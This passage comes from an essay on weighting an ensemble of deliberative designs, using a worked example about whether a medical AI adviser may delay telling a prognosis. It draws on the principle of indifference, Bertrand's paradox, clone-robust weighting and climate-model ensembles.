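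### Evidence for a single judgment

The measurement reading would gain support if the results from different designs converged as people deliberated longer. Suppose booklets and hearings produced 54% and 44% support after a weekend, 50% and 47% after a month, and 49% and 48% after three months. The most likely explanation would be that both were approaching the same judgment, and the company could justify giving more weight to the designs that reached it faster. If the gap stayed at ten points, the case for a single shared judgment would be much weaker.

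Convergence wouldn't prove the point, since people who spend three months together may agree because they are tired or want to stay on good terms, and all the panels may absorb the same news coverage. The evidence would be more convincing if the designs also converged with secret ballots, with little contact between participants outside the sessions, and in groups that started on opposite sides.

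A quicker test would put the same people through two designs. This follows John Stuart Mill's proposal to judge which of two things is better for someone by asking which they prefer once fully acquainted with both. The company could randomly assign half its participants to read the booklet first and attend hearings afterwards, and the other half to do the reverse. If both halves ended near 45%, people who knew both designs would have reached the same answer regardless of order. If the halves ended at 52% and 43%, the verdict would depend on the order, and averaging the two would need some justification other than accuracy.

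Even this test has a limit, which Sobel raised in earlier work on full information. Someone who has had many first kisses can't experience another the way someone who has never kissed anyone would. Similarly, participants who have watched a widow describe her husband's last week can't then read the booklet as if the subject were new to them, so a difference between the two halves could come from the order rather than from the lack of a common judgment.

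Both tests need real people. Simulated groups can converge just because the model already tends to give one answer, as probably happened in the Korean study. A company that ran its designs for three simulated months could see perfect convergence and learn only which answer its model tends to give.

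## How the choice of weights decides the verdict

Unless the company is predicting an event that someone else will organise, it has no fact it can look up to find the right weights, but it still has to choose some. This is the measure problem. As an argument, it runs:

1. Several defensible designs lead to different verdicts, and no agreed reason ranks any of them above the others.
2. If some designs produce a majority for yes and others a majority for no, some weightings turn the combined verdict into a yes and others turn it into a no.
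3. No neutral consideration picks out one weighting, or rules out so many that all the remaining ones agree.
4. A verdict is arbitrary if it depends on a choice that nobody has an agreed reason to make one way rather than another.
5. So on such questions the combined verdict is arbitrary, just as the verdict of one hand-picked design would be.

The claim about majorities is simple arithmetic. People can more reasonably dispute whether there is a neutral way to choose the weights, and whether a combined verdict is as arbitrary as a hand-picked one.

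### A weighting for every answer

The mean always lies between the lowest forecast and the highest, and it can take any value in that range. Suppose the company gives weight u to the design with 58% support and the rest to the design with 30%. Then:

combined support = 58u + 30(1 − u) = 30 + 28u

As u rises from 0 to 1, combined support takes every value from 30% to 58%, reaching 50% when u is 5/7. A rule against zero weights excludes only the endpoints, 30% and 58%, because the company can still make the other six designs' weights as small as it likes. The company can control a vote among the designs just as easily, because any design with more than half the weight decides the result.

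Nobody would defend a weighting that nearly ignores six of the eight designs, but the company could get a yes with a much milder one. Let w be the total weight of the four booklet designs, divided equally among them, and let the four hearings designs share the rest equally. Average support is 55% in the booklet designs and 40% in the hearings designs, so:

combined support = 55w + 40(1 − w) = 40 + 15w

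This passes 50% when w is 2/3, which gives each booklet design twice the weight of each hearings design. Someone could defend that ratio on the grounds that hearings reward the most confident expert, or defend the reverse on the grounds that half the participants never finish the booklet.

The other two features matter less. If the company varies only the weight of mixed groups, it needs to give them more than 79% of the total to get a majority for waiting. If it varies only the closing, even putting all the weight on joint statements produces an exact tie, so a dispute about closing alone can't produce a majority for waiting, though one about booklets and hearings can.

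### Splitting a design into versions

Giving every design equal weight is still a choice, because the result depends on how the company lists its designs. Suppose it asks three editors to each write the booklet and enters each version separately. The list now has 12 booklet designs and four hearings designs, so booklets have three quarters of the weight. Combined support rises to 51.25%, even though the forecasts are the same for all three versions.

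Suppose instead that the company has one booklet but notices that experts can answer questions in person, by live video or in recorded replies. It then has 12 hearings designs and four booklet designs. Suppose also that the forecasts again don't change. In the table below, all entries on the same list have equal weight.

| List | Mean support | Median support | Vote among the designs |
|---|---|---|---|
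| The original eight designs | 47.5% | 51.5% | 5 to 3 for yes |
| Three versions of each booklet design | 51.25% | 54% | 13 to 3 for yes |
| Three versions of each hearings design | 43.75% | 44% | 9 to 7 for no |

With the original list, the mean and the vote disagree. With either of the longer lists, all three rules agree, but one list produces a yes and the other a no. A company that used one of the longer lists and checked only whether the combination rule affected its answer would find the answer stable, even though the other longer list would reverse it.

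This can happen without any dishonesty. A team that finds hearings interesting will think of more ways to run them, and describing a design in more detail can triple its weight. A design that is left out gets a weight of zero. Some features also exist only under one option (a booklet can't appear by live video), so listing every possible combination gives more weight to whichever option has more details to vary.

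Since the three booklets have identical forecasts, it seems right for the company to treat them as near-duplicates, designs that differ only in ways that should not matter, and count them once. It is harder to decide which other designs to merge. Among people who have read the booklet, grouping and closing make little difference, and support ranges only from 52% to 58%. If the company therefore merged its four booklet designs into one entry at 55% and kept the four hearings designs separate, combined support would fall to 43%. Any correction for duplicates requires a judgment about which differences matter, and that judgment affects the weights.

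### Spreading weight over a continuous range

The company might hope to avoid this trouble by using a feature that comes in degrees, such as how long deliberation lasts, because then it has no list of versions to argue about. Suppose every length from one to nine days is defensible, and support for letting the adviser wait is 60% in deliberations shorter than three days and 45% in longer ones.

If the company spreads the weight evenly over the number of days, lengths under three days get a quarter of the weight because they cover two of the eight days in the range. Combined support is then 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 45 = 48.75%. But an organiser may care more about proportions than about days, since adding a day doubles a one-day event but hardly changes an eight-day one. Spreading the weight evenly over the logarithm of the length gives equal weight to the ranges from one to three days and from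 three to nine, since the length triples across each. Short deliberations then get half the weight, and combined support is 52.5%.

A third organiser might think about pace. If every deliberation covers the same material, the share covered per day is one divided by the number of days.

| What the company spreads evenly | Weight on lengths under three days | Combined support |
|---|---|---|
| Number of days | 1/4 | 48.75% |
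| Logarithm of the number of days | 1/2 | 52.5% |
| Share of the material covered per day | 3/4 | 56.25% |

These are cases of a general formula. If the company spreads the weight evenly over the number of days raised to the power k, short deliberations get a weight of 1/(3^k + 1), so combined support for waiting is 45 + 15/(3^k + 1) percent. The number of days corresponds to k = 1, pace to k = −1, and the logarithm to the limit as k approaches zero. By choosing k, the company can get any figure between 45% and 60%, with a majority for waiting whenever k is below about 0.63.

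The problem comes from transformations that stretch some parts of the range more than others. Measuring in hours instead of days would change nothing, because it multiplies every length by 24.

### The principle of indifference

People who defend equal weights usually rely on the principle of indifference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes named the principle, although he was critical of it. In his formulation, if we know of no reason to favour one of several alternatives, they all have equal probability.

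This applies directly when the weights are probabilities, as they are for a company predicting which design a regulator will use. When the weights are shares of influence, a defender needs a similar principle about fairness, which is to treat designs alike unless there is a reason not to. Both versions require someone to decide what counts as one alternative.

Sometimes the right weights are obvious. If a prize is behind one of three doors and you have no other information, each door has a one-third chance of hiding it, and nobody disputes how to count the doors. Similarly, if the law named three approved designs and ranked them equally, the company could reasonably give each a third of the weight. But nobody has fixed the number of ways to inform a citizen about a prognosis.

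The encyclopedia quotes an objection by Terrence Fine, who wrote on the foundations of probability in the 1970s. Someone who is truly ignorant about a set of alternatives is also ignorant about their combinations and subdivisions, yet the principle gives different probabilities depending on how the alternatives are combined or divided. The company faces this problem when it splits its booklet designs into three versions or merges them into one.

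For continuous ranges, the same entry uses an example adapted from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. The probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot depends on which measurement of the cubes is assumed to be spread evenly. If it is the side length, the probability is 1/2. A cube with a side of half a foot has faces of a quarter of a square foot and a volume of an eighth of a cubic foot, so the probability is 1/4 if the face areas are spread evenly and 1/8 if the volumes are.

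Physicists have faced a version of this problem in counting the ways to distribute particles among states. They can use several methods, each of which applies the principle of indifference to a different division of the alternatives. One method turned out to fit photons, another fits electrons, and a third fits no known particle. Physicists could not have worked out by reasoning alone which method fits which particle. A company predicting a regulator's choice can also use evidence, but on the definition reading no experiment can show that the company counted its designs wrongly.

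### Bertrand's chord

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example of this kind in the late 1880s. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circumference, and then pick a random chord, meaning a straight line that joins two points on the circle. How likely is it to be longer than the triangle's sides? There are at least three answers:

- Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and spread its direction evenly. The chord is longer if it runs inside the triangle's angle, which covers 60 of the 180 possible degrees, so the probability is 1/3.
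- Spread the chord's distance from the centre evenly. The chord is longer if that distance is less than half the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Spread the chord's midpoint evenly over the area of the circle. The midpoints of the longer chords fill a smaller circle with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Bertrand concluded that the question was ill-posed. Shackel explains why this threatens the principle of indifference in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*. A continuous range has infinitely many members, so they can't all have the same positive probability. Equal probabilities have to be assigned to equally large sets of members instead, which requires a way to measure the size of a set. In the deliberation example, "equally large" could mean covering the same number of days or the same proportional increase in length, so the company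 has to choose a measure before it can apply the principle.

One response is that Bertrand's question is really several questions, one for each way of picking a chord, each with a definite answer. Shackel attributes this view to the philosopher Louis Marinoff and answers it with van Fraassen's argument that the principle was supposed to turn an incomplete question into a definite one. Once somebody has said which quantity to spread evenly, the question is already definite and the principle isn't needed.

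### Using symmetry to choose a weighting

The physicist Edwin Jaynes thought the problem did have a unique answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he agreed that intuitions about which events are equally likely are unreliable, but proposed being indifferent between problems instead of events. If two problems leave us in the same state of knowledge, we should give them the same answer. Bertrand didn't specify which way the observer is facing, how big the circle is or where it lies, so changing any of these should not change the answer.

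Jaynes imagined tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor. The distribution of chords must not depend on the observer's orientation, so the probability of a chord can depend only on how far its midpoint is from the centre. The distribution must not depend on the circle's size either, and Jaynes showed that this leaves a family of distributions that differ in one number, q. The probability that a chord is longer than the side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is then (1/2)^q. Spreading the distance evenly corresponds to q = 1 and spreading the midpoint evenly over the area to q = 2, while the method that fixes one end of the chord doesn't belong to the family. The distribution must also stay the same if the circle is moved slightly to one side, which is true only if q = 1, so the probability is 1/2. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle, and the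 results of 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction closely.

If a similar argument worked for designs, the company would have its neutral weighting. Suppose the problem stays equivalent when booklets are swapped for hearings, mixed groups for like-minded ones, or secret ballots for joint statements. A series of these swaps can turn any of the eight designs into any other, so all eight would need the same weight. The original figure of 47.5% would then follow from symmetry.

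But the argument assumes that those three exchanges are the right ones. Once the company has noticed that hearings can take three formats, it has four ways of informing people: a booklet and three kinds of hearing. If exchanging any of these leaves an equivalent problem, each gets a quarter of the weight, and combined support is 43.75%. Symmetry therefore determines the weights only after the company has chosen how to describe the problem.

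Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, argues that the same three symmetries can produce any of Bertrand's three answers, because what it means to slide the circle depends on how someone picks the chord. In Jaynes's experiment, a single straw can cross both the original circle and the shifted one, which links the chords in the two circles, but a different way of picking chords links them differently. Shackel likewise replies that Bertrand's question includes nothing about lines crossing several circles, and that Jaynes therefore solved the problem of the straws instead of the general one.

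The company could apply two symmetries to length, but no set of weights satisfies both. If adding the same number of days makes the same difference whatever the starting length, then the ranges 1–3, 3–5, 5–7 and 7–9 days must have equal weight. If tripling the length also makes the same difference whatever the starting length, then the range 3–9 must have the same weight as 1–3. But 3–9 contains three of the two-day ranges, so its weight must also be three times that of 1–3. Both can be true only if every weight is zero, but the weights must add up to one.

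Jaynes admitted that his method might fail in this way. In his example, a mixture of wine and water is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three quarters wine. The answer is 1/2 if we treat all proportions of wine between a half and one as equally likely, but 1/3 if we treat all ratios of water to wine between zero and one as equally likely. Jaynes suggested that such problems leave so much unspecified that no answer can respect all the symmetries at once. Choosing weights for different lengths of deliberation looks much more like the wine problem than the straw problem.

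Swanson (2025), in *The Principles of Probability*, states the principle of indifference in a formal system of logic and reaches a less ambitious conclusion. Swanson finds that the principle requires only that rotating the circle makes no difference to the chord, so any answer to Bertrand's question from 0 to 1 is consistent with it.

In the same system, defining a new quantity can change the result. If all we know about a number is that it lies between 0 and 1, the principle implies nothing about where in that range it lies. If we add a second number, defined as one minus the first, the first must be as likely to lie below a half as above it. A different definition makes it as likely to lie below a third as above it. Swanson explains that the definition has changed the problem, because we can no longer tell which number was the original. By the same reasoning, if a company described a deliberation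 both by its length in days and by nine divided by that length, lengths under three days would get half the total weight and combined support would be 52.5%, which would not follow if the company used only the length in days.

### Averaging over the weightings

Averaging all the weightings doesn't spare the company from having to choose one, because an average of weightings is itself a weighting. For example, averaging a weighting that gives booklets 40% of the total with one that gives them 80% produces a weighting that gives them 60%, and someone could ask why the company counted the two equally.

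Treating every possible weighting as equally likely also makes the result depend on how the designs are listed. With the original eight designs, the average of all possible weightings gives each design an eighth, because the calculation treats them all alike, and combined support is again 47.5%. When each booklet design is listed in three versions, each of the 16 entries gets a sixteenth, and combined support rises to 51.25%.

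Shackel makes a general version of this objection. He calls the strategy meta-indifference, meaning indifference between ways of assigning probabilities. Averaging over those ways requires choosing a weight for each, and there are many ways to do that. Averaging over the possible sets of weights raises the same question, so the strategy leads to an endless regress.

### Asking experts for the weights

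The company could instead show experts its list of designs and ask how much each should count. Research on how people judge probabilities suggests that this would only partly solve the problem with lists, even though the experts know things about deliberation that the principle of indifference leaves out.

Decision analysts often ask experts for the probabilities of a set of events. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that the answers are biased towards giving every listed event the same probability, so they change when the analyst divides the same possibilities differently. Fox and Clemen call this partition dependence, and suspect that people start by assigning equal probabilities to every listed event and then adjust too little for what they know.

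The wording of a question alone may change the possibilities someone considers. If you ask people how likely it is that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, they may think of two possibilities, yes and no, but if you ask how likely it is that the hottest day will be Sunday, they may think of seven. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of experiments by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich, found support for partition dependence overall, but the effect varied more with context than expected.

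Assigning weights is closer to dividing up a budget than to estimating a probability. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, report that people also tend to spread money among beneficiaries, and pleasant experiences over future periods, in ways that depend on how they group the options. None of these experiments asked anyone to weight deliberative designs, but it would be surprising if grouping had no effect on those weights.

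Suppose the experts think, on reflection, that booklets deserve 60% of the weight, which would give combined support of 49%, but the weight they write down for booklets is halfway between 60% and the share booklets would get if every entry counted equally. If they see the original eight designs, they give booklets 55%, and combined support is 48.25%. If they see the list with three versions of each booklet design, they give booklets 67.5%, and combined support is 50.1%. The way someone else typed up the list would then lead the same experts, with the same opinions, to approve of an adviser that waits.

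The halfway adjustment is invented, and a careful company could reduce the bias. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a person's judgment as a combination of their real support for an event and the influence of a prior belief, aiming to make judgments depend less on the partition. This can help when the list distorts experts' considered view, but not when they have no view about whether recorded answers should count as a separate design. It also doesn't settle whose view should count when experts disagree.

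### Less arbitrary than a single design

A defender of the ensemble can accept all this and still argue that the combined verdict is less arbitrary than the verdict of one hand-picked design. If the company runs a single design, its choice of design can put support anywhere from 30% to 58%. Reasonable weightings of the ensemble give a much narrower range.

The range of possible combined support is narrower if everyone agrees that no design should count for less than half or more than double its equal share. With eight designs, the equal share is 12.5%, so every weight must lie between 6.25% and 25%. Combined support is highest when every design first gets 6.25%, which uses half the total weight, and the rest goes to the designs with the highest forecasts until each reaches its limit. The designs at 58% and 56% then get 25% each, the design at 54% gets 18.75%, and combined support is 51.9%.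 Favouring the lowest forecasts in the same way gives 41.4%.

The range has shrunk from 28 points to 10.4. If the company doubles the weight of any one design and shrinks the others in proportion, combined support stays between 45% and 49%, so the answer is still no. To get a yes, the company would have to favour several designs at once, and critics could see that once it published its weights. Choosing to commission a single deliberation with a booklet would affect the result more, and hardly anyone would notice that choice.

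This reply shows that averaging can help with other questions. Suppose all eight forecasts were 12 points higher. Two designs would still produce a majority against letting the adviser wait, so a company that ran a single event could get either answer. But every weighting within the agreed limits would produce a majority in favor, with support between 53.4% and 63.9%. People who disagreed about the weights could still agree on what to do. The original argument therefore goes too far if it implies that averaging never helps.

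In the actual example, though, the limits allow any figure from 41.4% to 51.9%, a range that includes 50%. The company can therefore follow the rule on weights and still get either answer on whether the adviser may wait. A narrower range makes the figure less arbitrary, but the decision still depends on the choice of weights.

If the limits were tighter, so that no weight could be more than about 1.4 times the equal share or less than the equal share divided by 1.4, every permitted weighting would produce a no. But the company would need an agreed reason to set the limit at 1.4 instead of 2, and a critic who wanted a yes could fairly point out that the company knew how each limit would affect the verdict.

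The limits also depend on the list. With three versions of each booklet design, the equal share is a sixteenth, and keeping every weight between half and double that share gives an even narrower range, from 47.1% to 54.2%, but most of it now lies above 50%. Asking experts for a range of weights instead of exact ones might not remove this dependence on the list, since *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* found that people's lower and upper estimates of a probability also depend on how the possibilities are divided.

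A narrow range also doesn't show that the figures inside it are close to the right answer. Averages vary less than the numbers that go into them, even when those numbers are random. If the public has a single considered judgment and the designs' errors tend to cancel, that judgment is probably near the middle of the range. But if considered judgment depends partly on the weights, the company has reduced how much people can disagree without giving those who wanted the other answer on this question a reason to accept the result.

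## Setting the weights by similarity, quality or past accuracy

A company with no agreed reason to favour any of its designs could let a formula set the weights. Some formulas give less weight to designs that resemble each other, and others give more to designs with a good record or a high quality score. Somebody has to choose an input for each formula, and in the invented example that input can decide whether the adviser may wait.

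### Clones

Near-copies are an old problem in elections. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman introduced a test for voting rules called independence of clones. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang explain it informally as the requirement that adding an option equivalent to an existing one should not change the result.

The Borda count fails this test. Suppose the publics in three designs rank waiting above telling and those in the other two prefer telling, so waiting wins. The company then adds a second way of telling, which every public ranks just below the first. The original way of telling now wins, with seven Borda points to waiting's six.

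Listing three versions of a booklet causes a similar problem, except that Tideman's test is about options, whereas the designs in an ensemble are voters. In an ordinary election, a thousand citizens who agree should still have a thousand votes, but designs have no such claim to equal weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2025) makes this point about benchmarks, the sets of tasks on which researchers compare AI models. Each task in effect votes on which model is best, but the votes need not be equal, and tasks that test nearly the same skill should share their weight.

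### Sharing weight among near-duplicates

Procaccia and his co-authors found this problem in AI training. Developers often show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and use the choices to fit a reward function, which scores answers. Adding near-copies of answers to the data can change the scores that the standard fitting method produces. In one test, the researchers had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play annotators who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance had the highest average score until the researchers added near-copies to the data, after which descriptions about art scored highest.

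Their remedy treats every possible answer as a point in a space. Each answer in the data gets a weight equal to the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. With answers at three corners of a square, the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third answer, a tenth of a side away, gives the pair a total weight of 0.42, and the other two answers lose only a little. In the Paris test, this weighting kept the average scores roughly the same after the researchers added the near-copies.

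But Berriaud and Wattenhofer object to the very uneven split of the pair's weight, with 0.395 for the copy and 0.025 for the original. The split matters if the company's forecasts are imperfect, because nearly all the pair's weight rests on one forecast and its error, when the average of the two would probably be more accurate. With perfect forecasts it would hardly matter, since near-duplicate designs have almost the same verdict.

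Berriaud and Wattenhofer propose a different rule, which places an imaginary voter at every point within some distance r of at least one design. Each voter divides one vote equally among all the designs within r, and a design's weight is its share of the total vote. A design with no close neighbours receives its voters' full votes, while near-duplicates have almost the same voters and split their votes. They prove that in ordinary geometric space every design gets some weight, near-duplicates get nearly equal weights, and moving a design slightly changes the weights only slightly. They also prove that adding a near-duplicate has almost no effect on the weights of designs more than 2r away.

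Berriaud and Wattenhofer also show that no rule can have every property one might want. Suppose the list has one hearings design and three almost identical booklet designs, and a group of near-duplicates must always have the same total weight as one design. The booklets then share a weight of 1/2. If two of them come from the same editor and differ only by a comma, they count as one design, so they get 1/8 each and the other editor's booklet gets 1/4. If all three differ from each other equally, each gets 1/6. Because the three are nearly identical, changing a few words can turn one case into the other and move the weight of the other editor's booklet between 1/4 and 1/6. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore let a group's total weight change somewhat when it gains a member.

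### Choosing the distance

Either rule would correct for the company listing three versions of each booklet design. Everybody agrees that the versions are close, so they would share the weight of a single entry, and combined support would return to about 47.5%. The rules are harder to apply when people dispute how close two designs are, because both start from a distance between entries, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the user to supply.

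Suppose the company has three designs that last two, four and eight days, and support for waiting is 60% in the shortest and 45% in the other two. Equal weights give exactly 50%. The table shows the result of each rule with distance measured in days and in doublings (the difference between the logarithms). For the nearest-share rule, the range is one to nine days. For the local vote, r is the distance between the two shortest designs.

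| Distance | Share of the range nearest each design | Local vote |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 48.75% | 49.5% |
| Doublings | 52.1% | 50.6% |

If length is measured in days, the two shortest designs are close together, so under the local vote they share some of their voters and get a weight of 0.3 each, while the longest gets 0.4. If it is measured in doublings, the three designs are evenly spaced, so the middle one shares voters with both neighbours and gets 0.25, while the others get 0.375 each. Under either rule, the company can get a majority for or against waiting by choosing which scale to use.

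The company faced the same choice when it tried to spread weight over a continuous range. Procaccia and his co-authors show that their weighting approximates the result of including every possible answer in the space. If the company applied it to lengths, the weights would approach an even spread over days or over their logarithms, depending on the unit, as it listed more lengths. The method therefore removes the influence of the list, but someone still has to choose the unit and decide where the space ends. The researchers also note that other weightings would protect against clones.

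The local vote also needs a radius. If the radius is very small, no two designs share any voters, and if it is very large, all designs share almost all of them. The weights are nearly equal in both cases. Berriaud and Wattenhofer observe that a person who weights tasks equally might think the tasks are all different, all alike or arranged symmetrically.

If the company places the eight original designs at the corners of a box, with one dimension for each feature, every corner is a mirror image of every other, however long the sides are. Any rule that treats mirror images alike must give all eight designs the same weight, which produces 47.5% again. To get a different answer, the company has to say that a feature matters more in some designs than in others.

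One adviser to the company might argue that grouping and closing matter little to people who have only read a booklet, since they have little new to discuss, but change the whole event after a hearing. The company would then merge the four booklet designs and keep the hearings designs separate, which would give 43%, as calculated earlier. Another adviser might argue that grouping and closing matter little to people who have questioned a palliative care doctor for an afternoon, whereas people who have only read a booklet depend on their group for everything else. Counting the hearings designs as one, with 40% support, and the booklet designs as four would give 52%. Both arguments are reasonable, and an experiment could not fully settle the matter, because the advisers disagree partly about which differences ought to count.

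To avoid the argument, the company might treat designs as similar when their forecasts are similar. The local vote gives 45.0% with a radius of two percentage points and 44.0% with a radius of five. Support falls because the five yes verdicts all lie between 51% and 58%, so they share weight, while the three no verdicts are far apart. Having similar forecasts is a poor reason to discount the yes verdicts. If designs that work in very different ways lead to the same verdict, their agreement may be the best evidence the company has. A sensible distance measure compares how the designs work, and the company should choose it before seeing any forecasts.

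### A measure over options

Philosophers have used a related method to protect the Borda count from clones. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) ask what people should do when they are unsure which moral theory is true. They treat each theory as a voter, weighted by the person's credence in it (how probable the person thinks it is). When the theories can only rank options, they recommend the Borda count.

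In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill's main objection to rules that always elect a Condorcet winner is that when someone becomes more confident in a theory, these rules can make the overall ranking worse by that theory's standards. The same argument would apply to an ensemble, where it would be odd if giving a design more weight led to an outcome its public liked less.

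The philosopher Graham Oddie raised an objection involving a runaway train that is about to kill five people. Sophie can do nothing, flick a switch so that the train kills one person instead, or push a large man in front of the train, which would stop it but kill him. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks flicking first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She has 30% credence in each of two versions of Kantianism. Both rank doing nothing first, but one ranks flicking above pushing and the other ranks them equally. An option's score under a theory is the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, and Sophie averages these scores, weighting each theory by her credence in it.

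| Options | Do nothing | Flick the switch | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch moves one way | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| Switch moves left or right, with the same result | 0.6 | 0.5 for each direction | −1.6 |

It is absurd to say that Sophie should flick the switch if it moves only one way but do nothing if it moves both ways, because the direction makes no difference to anyone.

MacAskill solves this by giving each option a measure, which works like a size. The sizes of flicking left and flicking right add up to the size of flicking the switch before it was divided. An option's score is the total size of the options it beats minus the total size of those that beat it. Dividing an option into versions then has no effect, and if the three original options have equal sizes, flicking the switch wins whether or not it is divided.

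The choice of measure can still decide which option wins. With Sophie's credences, flicking the switch wins if pushing the man has more than 2/7 of the total size, and doing nothing wins if pushing has less. Pushing comes last in both cases. To find out whether she may flick the switch, Sophie would have to know how much of the space of possible actions consists of pushing the man, and it is hard to imagine what would settle that. If the company used this method to choose between waiting, offering and telling, it would need sizes for those options as well as weights for its designs.

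Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, also finds the Borda count implausibly sensitive to clones, but he derives the weights on options from the voters' rankings instead of fixing them beforehand. With this method, the company would not have to measure a space of actions, but it would still have to decide how much each design's ranking should count.

### One model, one vote

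Climate scientists have extensive experience combining forecasts from different models, and they have argued openly about how to weight them. Research institutes run the same experiments on their own climate models, which differ because each institute makes different but plausible choices about what to include and how. Climate scientists have usually given every model equal weight, which Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) call "model democracy", or "one model one vote", in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*.

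They say it assumes that the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and scattered around the truth, and that the range of their projections reflects how uncertain scientists are. None of this strictly holds. Many models share ideas or large parts of their code, some reproduce today's climate much worse than others, and a flaw common to all of them would bias the whole set. The range may be too wide because it includes unrealistic models, or too narrow because every model leaves out the same process.

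*Maximum-Entropy Weighting of Multi-Component Earth Climate Models* (2011) describes a climate model as a series of choices, one for each component, just as a deliberative design is. It warns that combining whatever models happen to exist gives a "rather arbitrary" result unless someone has computed every combination of those choices. The company's eight designs cover every combination of three features, but they leave out any features or options the company didn't think to list.

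Knutti and his co-authors give more weight to models that fit observations and less to models that resemble others:

weight of model i ∝ exp(−D_i²/σ_D²) ÷ (1 + Σ exp(−S_ij²/σ_S²)), summed over all other models j

Here D_i is the distance between model i and the observations, and S_ij is the distance between models i and j. The symbol ∝ means that the researchers rescale the weights to add up to one. The top of the fraction is larger for more accurate models. It is 1 for a model that matches the observations perfectly, 0.37 for one at a distance of σ_D, and 0.02 for one at twice that distance. The bottom is larger for models that resemble others. It is about 1 for a model unlike any other and about 2 for a model with one exact copy, so the model and its copy each get half the weight the model would get alone, and adding the copy doesn't change the result.

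The researchers applied this to Arctic sea ice in September. Some models simulate almost no ice today, and others simulate more in 2100 than the Arctic has now, so equal weights are hard to defend. The team compared the models with records from 1980 to 2013 of the ice's extent and trend, and of Arctic temperatures and their variability. In a moderate-emissions scenario, the full set of models was inconclusive about 2100, while the weighted set pointed to a nearly ice-free September, with a likely upper limit of about four million square kilometres.

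Knutti and his co-authors admit that the formula still depends on people choosing which observations matter, how to measure the distances and how large to make σ_D and σ_S. A large σ_D brings back model democracy, and a small one puts nearly all the weight on a few models. To find a reasonable value, they treated each model in turn as the real climate and used the others to predict it. With σ_D at 0.37, the model treated as real fell inside the predicted range about 90% of the time, as it should. When they used only one model from each institution, the same test gave 0.57, which would widen the range of the projections by about a fifth. They say there is no objective way to choose the best values, though their conclusions held under different ones. They ask anyone who weights models to publish the unweighted results too.

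The argument became more pressing a few years later, when several new climate models projected faster warming than other evidence supported. In its 2021 assessment, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected global temperature by combining the models with observed warming and separate estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, rather than simply averaging the models.

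Even with good observations, fitted weights don't always beat equal ones. *A barycenter-based approach for the multi-model ensembling of subseasonal forecasts* (2023) found that fitting the weights did not significantly improve forecasts of weather a few weeks ahead, although an earlier study had found a significant improvement. The paper suggests that less than ten years of forecasts may be too little to find stable weights. A company that has held two real deliberations has far less data for fitting them.

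### What designs could be scored against

Only the denominator of Knutti's formula carries over to deliberation, with the same problem about distance as before. The numerator depends on D_i, which requires observations. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations* (2017) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers estimate the weights by comparing simulations of the past with records of the past, then use the same weights for the future. This too rests on an unproven assumption, that weights fitted to the past will suit the future, but temperatures in 1990 and 2090 are at least the same kind of thing. There is no record of what publics truly concluded in 1990, only the results of particular deliberations.

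If the company treats one design's forecast as an observation and scores every design by how close its forecast comes to it, the combined result mostly repeats the chosen forecast, even though the calculation looks rigorous. For example, when all eight designs are scored against the 54% forecast for a booklet, mixed groups and a secret ballot, with σ_D at five points and no discount for similarity, combined support is 54.0%. When they are scored against the 44% forecast for hearings with mixed groups and a secret ballot, it is 45.2%.

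A real event tests the forecast for a design, not the design itself. If the company forecast that 35% of participants would sign a statement in favour and 45% do, it should correct the forecast. It has no reason to give the design less weight, because a difference from a language model's forecast doesn't mean the participants did anything wrong.

Reducing the weight of designs that are hard to forecast would also bias the ensemble. Opinions are easiest to predict when they don't change, and in the Korean reactor poll a forecaster who assumed no change would have beaten every simulation. Weighting by forecast accuracy would therefore tend to favour designs that leave opinions unchanged, although the point of deliberation is to find out what people would think after it.

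Past accuracy is properly used one step earlier, in forecasting the verdict for each design. If the company has forecasts from six language models for the same design, it can give more weight to the models that have predicted real events well. That improves the forecast v(d) but doesn't determine the design's weight w(d).

A defender of accuracy weights could suggest that the company run each design on medical questions that a trial will soon settle, such as whether a reminder service reduces missed appointments, and see which publics come closest to the trial's result. This would be evidence of how well each design helps people judge facts. But the company's question is mostly about values, and a design that makes people good at predicting missed appointments may be no better at helping them weigh a patient's peace of mind against time to say goodbye. The company would be extrapolating from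 one kind of question to another, rather than from one period to another as climate scientists do.

### Deliberative polls as a yardstick

DeliberationBench, the test of chatbot influence described earlier, uses real polls as a standard, roughly as climate scientists use observations. Hewitt and colleagues drew on four American polls from 2019 to 2023, each with between 393 and 962 participants.

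The researchers left out immigration, among other subjects, because the information had changed since the most recent poll, and they expect many of the other results to need replacing soon, especially on AI. All their data come from the United States, and they acknowledge that people from communitarian or Confucian traditions might not accept the standard. A chatbot could also do better than a poll, for instance by giving someone a fact that the poll's participants never heard. The researchers therefore want people to investigate large differences between the chatbot and the poll case by case, rather than count every one against the chatbot.

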